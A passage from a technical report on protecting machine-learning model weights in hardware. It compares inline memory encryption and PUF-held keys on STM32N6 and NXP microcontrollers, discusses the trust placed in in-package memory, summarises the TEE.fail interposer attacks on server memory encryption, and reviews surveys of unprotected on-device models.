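Some layers run on the main processor, which can't decrypt weights, so the accelerator decrypts those layers' weights first and writes a temporary copy to the memory area for intermediate results. In STMicroelectronics' example, a small digit classifier, that area is on the chip. If a designer put it in external RAM, the decrypted weights would cross the bus that the encryption is meant to protect.

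### AES at the memory interface

The STM32N6 has a second encryption unit, which covers all traffic to chosen regions of external memory. According to STMicroelectronics' *Memory cipher engine (MCE)*, it offers AES with a 128-bit or 256-bit key, or Noekeon, another published cipher. The accelerator's requests should pass through this unit too, so a designer who prefers AES to the Keccak-based cipher can probably use it for weights.

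The unit has two main modes. Stream mode uses AES in counter mode and takes 11 cycles, which can overlap with the wait for memory. STMicroelectronics warns that this mode doesn't protect against bit flips and is vulnerable to side-channel attacks. In block mode, as in AES-XTS, flipping one stored bit scrambles a whole 16-byte block. Block mode's more secure setting resists side-channel attacks but takes 25 cycles for the first 16 bytes.

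The block mode derives a new key for every 32 bytes from their address. The two 16-byte halves appear to share that key, so identical halves would produce identical ciphertext. In a model with many zeros, this could show an attacker where some of the repeated data are, but not their values.

STMicroelectronics doesn't list authentication tags as a feature of either unit. An attacker with probes could therefore alter the stored weights, and the accelerator would still use them.

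A well-designed cipher does not protect memory if software sets it up incorrectly. STMicroelectronics' November 2025 security advisory, *STM32Cube software MCE driver encryption with zero value key in STM32N6*, describes a programming error in the AES unit's driver. Affected versions encrypted external memory with a key of zero, so someone with physical access could decrypt it without attacking AES. The company could fix the driver in software, but a product already in use would still need the update, and its owner would have to encrypt the stored data again.

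### A PUF that holds the key

NXP's LPC55S microcontrollers show how a commercial chip combines a PUF with a cipher. NXP's *LPC55Sxx PRINCE Real-Time Data Encryption* (2023) describes the process:

1. During setup, the chip measures its SRAM PUF and produces an activation code, which serves as helper data.
2. The chip generates a random 128-bit key for each of three memory regions. The PUF turns each one into a key code, a wrapped form that only this chip can unwrap.
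3. The chip saves the activation code and key codes in a protected part of its flash.
4. At every reset, the chip rebuilds the keys and sends them to the cipher over internal wires that software can't read.

The cipher is PRINCE, a published block cipher designed for low latency. NXP says it adds no delay when the processor reads from flash. The PUF keeps the keys secret while the power is off, and PRINCE protects the data. However, this version encrypts only the flash inside the chip, which someone probing the board couldn't read even without encryption.

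#### Tags on external flash

NXP also offers IPED, a version of PRINCE for external flash, in its RW61x, MCX N and i.MX RT700 chip families. NXP's *Encrypted XIP using IPED* explains that the RW61x, a family of wireless microcontrollers, stores an 8-byte authentication tag after every 32 bytes of ciphertext, so the data take up 25% more flash. One tag for every 64 bytes would halve this overhead, but small blocks suit a processor that runs programs straight from flash and jumps between addresses.

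The guide also shows how each chip can receive the same encrypted update, decrypt it, and encrypt it again with its own key before storing it in flash. By default, NXP's examples put the private key for decrypting updates in the startup program, so the developer must encrypt that program too. Giving every device the same private key would carry the same risk as a shared model key. The guide doesn't explain whether the flash encryption key comes from a PUF.

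#### Chips with both a PUF and an accelerator

The MCX N and i.MX RT700 families are closer to the design proposed in 2018. NXP's block diagram for MCX N shows a neural accelerator, a PUF and a PRINCE unit on the external flash interface. NXP advertises encryption and authentication of external code and data for both families. It does not explain in either description whether the PUF supplies the PRINCE key.

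The RT700 also has a PUF (NXP, *i.MX RT700*), but its accelerator can't read external memory directly. According to NXP's *i.MX RT700 eIQ Neutron NPU Enablement and Performance* (2025), the accelerator can reach only 5.5 MB of internal RAM. If a model is in external flash, NXP's software copies the weights into that RAM piece by piece as the network runs. IPED could decrypt them during the copy, so they would be readable only inside the chip, but software with access to the internal RAM could still read them. The STM32N6's own unit normally avoids this by decrypting the weights inside the accelerator.

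NXP's guide to the accelerator gives no speed measurements with encryption turned on. Without encryption, an image classifier with about 4 million weights took 14.3 milliseconds from internal RAM and 27.9 milliseconds from external flash. If flash speed is the limit and the RT700 uses the same tags as the RW61x, the 25% of extra data would raise the flash time to about 35 milliseconds.

The table compares these chips. "Not stated" means that the guides and product pages described above don't give the answer.

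| Product | Cipher | Source of the key | Authentication tags | Does it cover the accelerator's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32N6, unit in the accelerator | Based on Keccak-p[200] | Loaded by trusted software | None listed | Yes |
| STM32N6, memory cipher engine | AES or Noekeon | Loaded by software | None listed | Probably |
| NXP LPC55S | PRINCE | SRAM PUF | None listed | No, internal flash only |
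| NXP RW61x | PRINCE | Not stated | 8 bytes for every 32 | Covers external flash generally |
| NXP MCX N | PRINCE | Not stated, though the chip has a PUF | Advertised | Not stated |
| NXP i.MX RT700 | PRINCE | Not stated, though the chip has a PUF | Not stated | Possible, as software copies the weights in |

These microcontrollers run small networks, so their protection doesn't show that a phone could decrypt weights at the 35 GB per second the example language model would require.

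### Memory in the same package

Datacentre graphics processors commonly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips in the same package as the processor. Lee and colleagues note that some security designs treat in-package memory as secure because it has no exposed bus. A processor designed this way can leave the weights unencrypted in HBM and avoid the overhead of decrypting them on every pass.

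This assumes that the attacker won't open the package and reach the wiring inside. That may be reasonable for a server in a guarded building, but it is riskier for a device whose owner can keep it for months and break several copies. The package also doesn't stop every attack on the memory. HBM is still DRAM, so a Rowhammer attack might be able to flip its bits.

The system must also protect the weights on their way into the package. They usually come from a disk through the host processor's memory, both of which are outside the package. The system must keep the weights encrypted along that route and deliver the key only to a genuine processor.

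Many phones mount their DRAM directly on top of the processor, often in a separate package soldered to the processor's. An attacker with the right tools can remove the DRAM without opening either package. This is harder than probing exposed wires on a board, but DRAM mounted this way still warrants less trust than memory sealed in the same package as the processor.

### Reading encrypted server memory

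Intel and AMD server processors encrypt their external DRAM to protect customers' data from the people who run the servers. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes the aim as protecting the privacy and integrity of whole virtual machines or graphics processors. In 2025, *TEE.fail* and two other research projects, Battering RAM and WireTap, showed that someone with physical access could defeat this protection.

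All three attacks used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker access the traffic. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the first two worked only with DDR4 memory, while TEE.fail also works with the newer DDR5. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the TEE.fail equipment cost under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000.

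#### What the encryption left visible

The processors use AES-XTS, which SC Media identifies as the weakness behind TEE.fail. AES-XTS has no counter, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. This is a much bigger problem for a running program than for fixed weights.

If a program signing a message repeatedly writes 0 or 1 to the same memory location, depending on the next bit of a secret number, someone watching the bus sees the data switching between two ciphertexts. The attacker doesn't know which one stands for 1, but has only two possibilities to try. With a counter, every write would produce a new ciphertext and the pattern would disappear.

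AMD had added a feature called Ciphertext Hiding to stop software on the server from reading encrypted memory, but an interposer can still read the ciphertext from the wires. The researchers extracted cryptographic keys from AMD's system with this feature on, and from Intel's equivalent system.

Without a counter, the processor also has no protection against replay, so an attacker who can write to memory could restore old data.

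#### How this affects a model's owner

TEE.fail threatens weights mainly by letting an attacker impersonate a secure machine. Before sending a model's key to a server, the owner can ask for an attestation, a signed statement that the server is genuine and running the approved program. An attacker can sign a false statement with an attestation key extracted from the processor, and the owner then sends the model key to a machine that doesn't protect it.

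SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects work on its graphics processors. Attackers can run AI workloads without the protection while appearing to have it, and they don't have to open the graphics processor's package or read its HBM. Trusting in-package memory is therefore not enough if an attacker can steal the keys that prove the machine is genuine.

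TEE.fail also requires control of the server's operating system kernel. That rules out a visitor with only a few minutes at the hardware, but not the server's operator, who may be the person the encryption is meant to keep out. The owner of a phone or camera may have the same access. The interposer wouldn't fit most phones because their memory is soldered in place.

According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a mitigation for TEE.fail. The encryption mode is built into the processor, so a full fix would probably need new hardware. Until then, customers who rely on these systems also have to trust anyone with physical access to the memory slots.

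### How many deployed models have any protection?

Many apps don't even encrypt the model file. *All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews two surveys of Android apps. The first, from 2019, examined 16,500 apps and extracted 211 models. Of these, 39.2% were obfuscated and 19.2% were encrypted, so at least 41.6% had neither protection. The second survey found that 34% to 76% of models were unprotected, depending on which of three app stores they came from. More than 80 apps shared one of the models, so a single theft can expose many products.

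Both surveys predate the spread of language models on phones, which companies may protect more carefully. But the surveys also count protection that wouldn't stop someone from probing the board. An app can encrypt its model file and still decrypt it into DRAM before use, as OpenVINO did in the cold-boot attack described earlier. The share of models that stay encrypted until they reach the accelerator is therefore probably smaller than the share stored in encrypted files.

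Research on stronger protection has been slow to reach products. Nayan and colleagues found that many published defences had no public code or couldn't be reproduced, and that some performed worse on real models than their papers reported. A company whose chip already has inline encryption can avoid much of the work of implementing a defence, but it still has to turn the feature on and replace the sample key.
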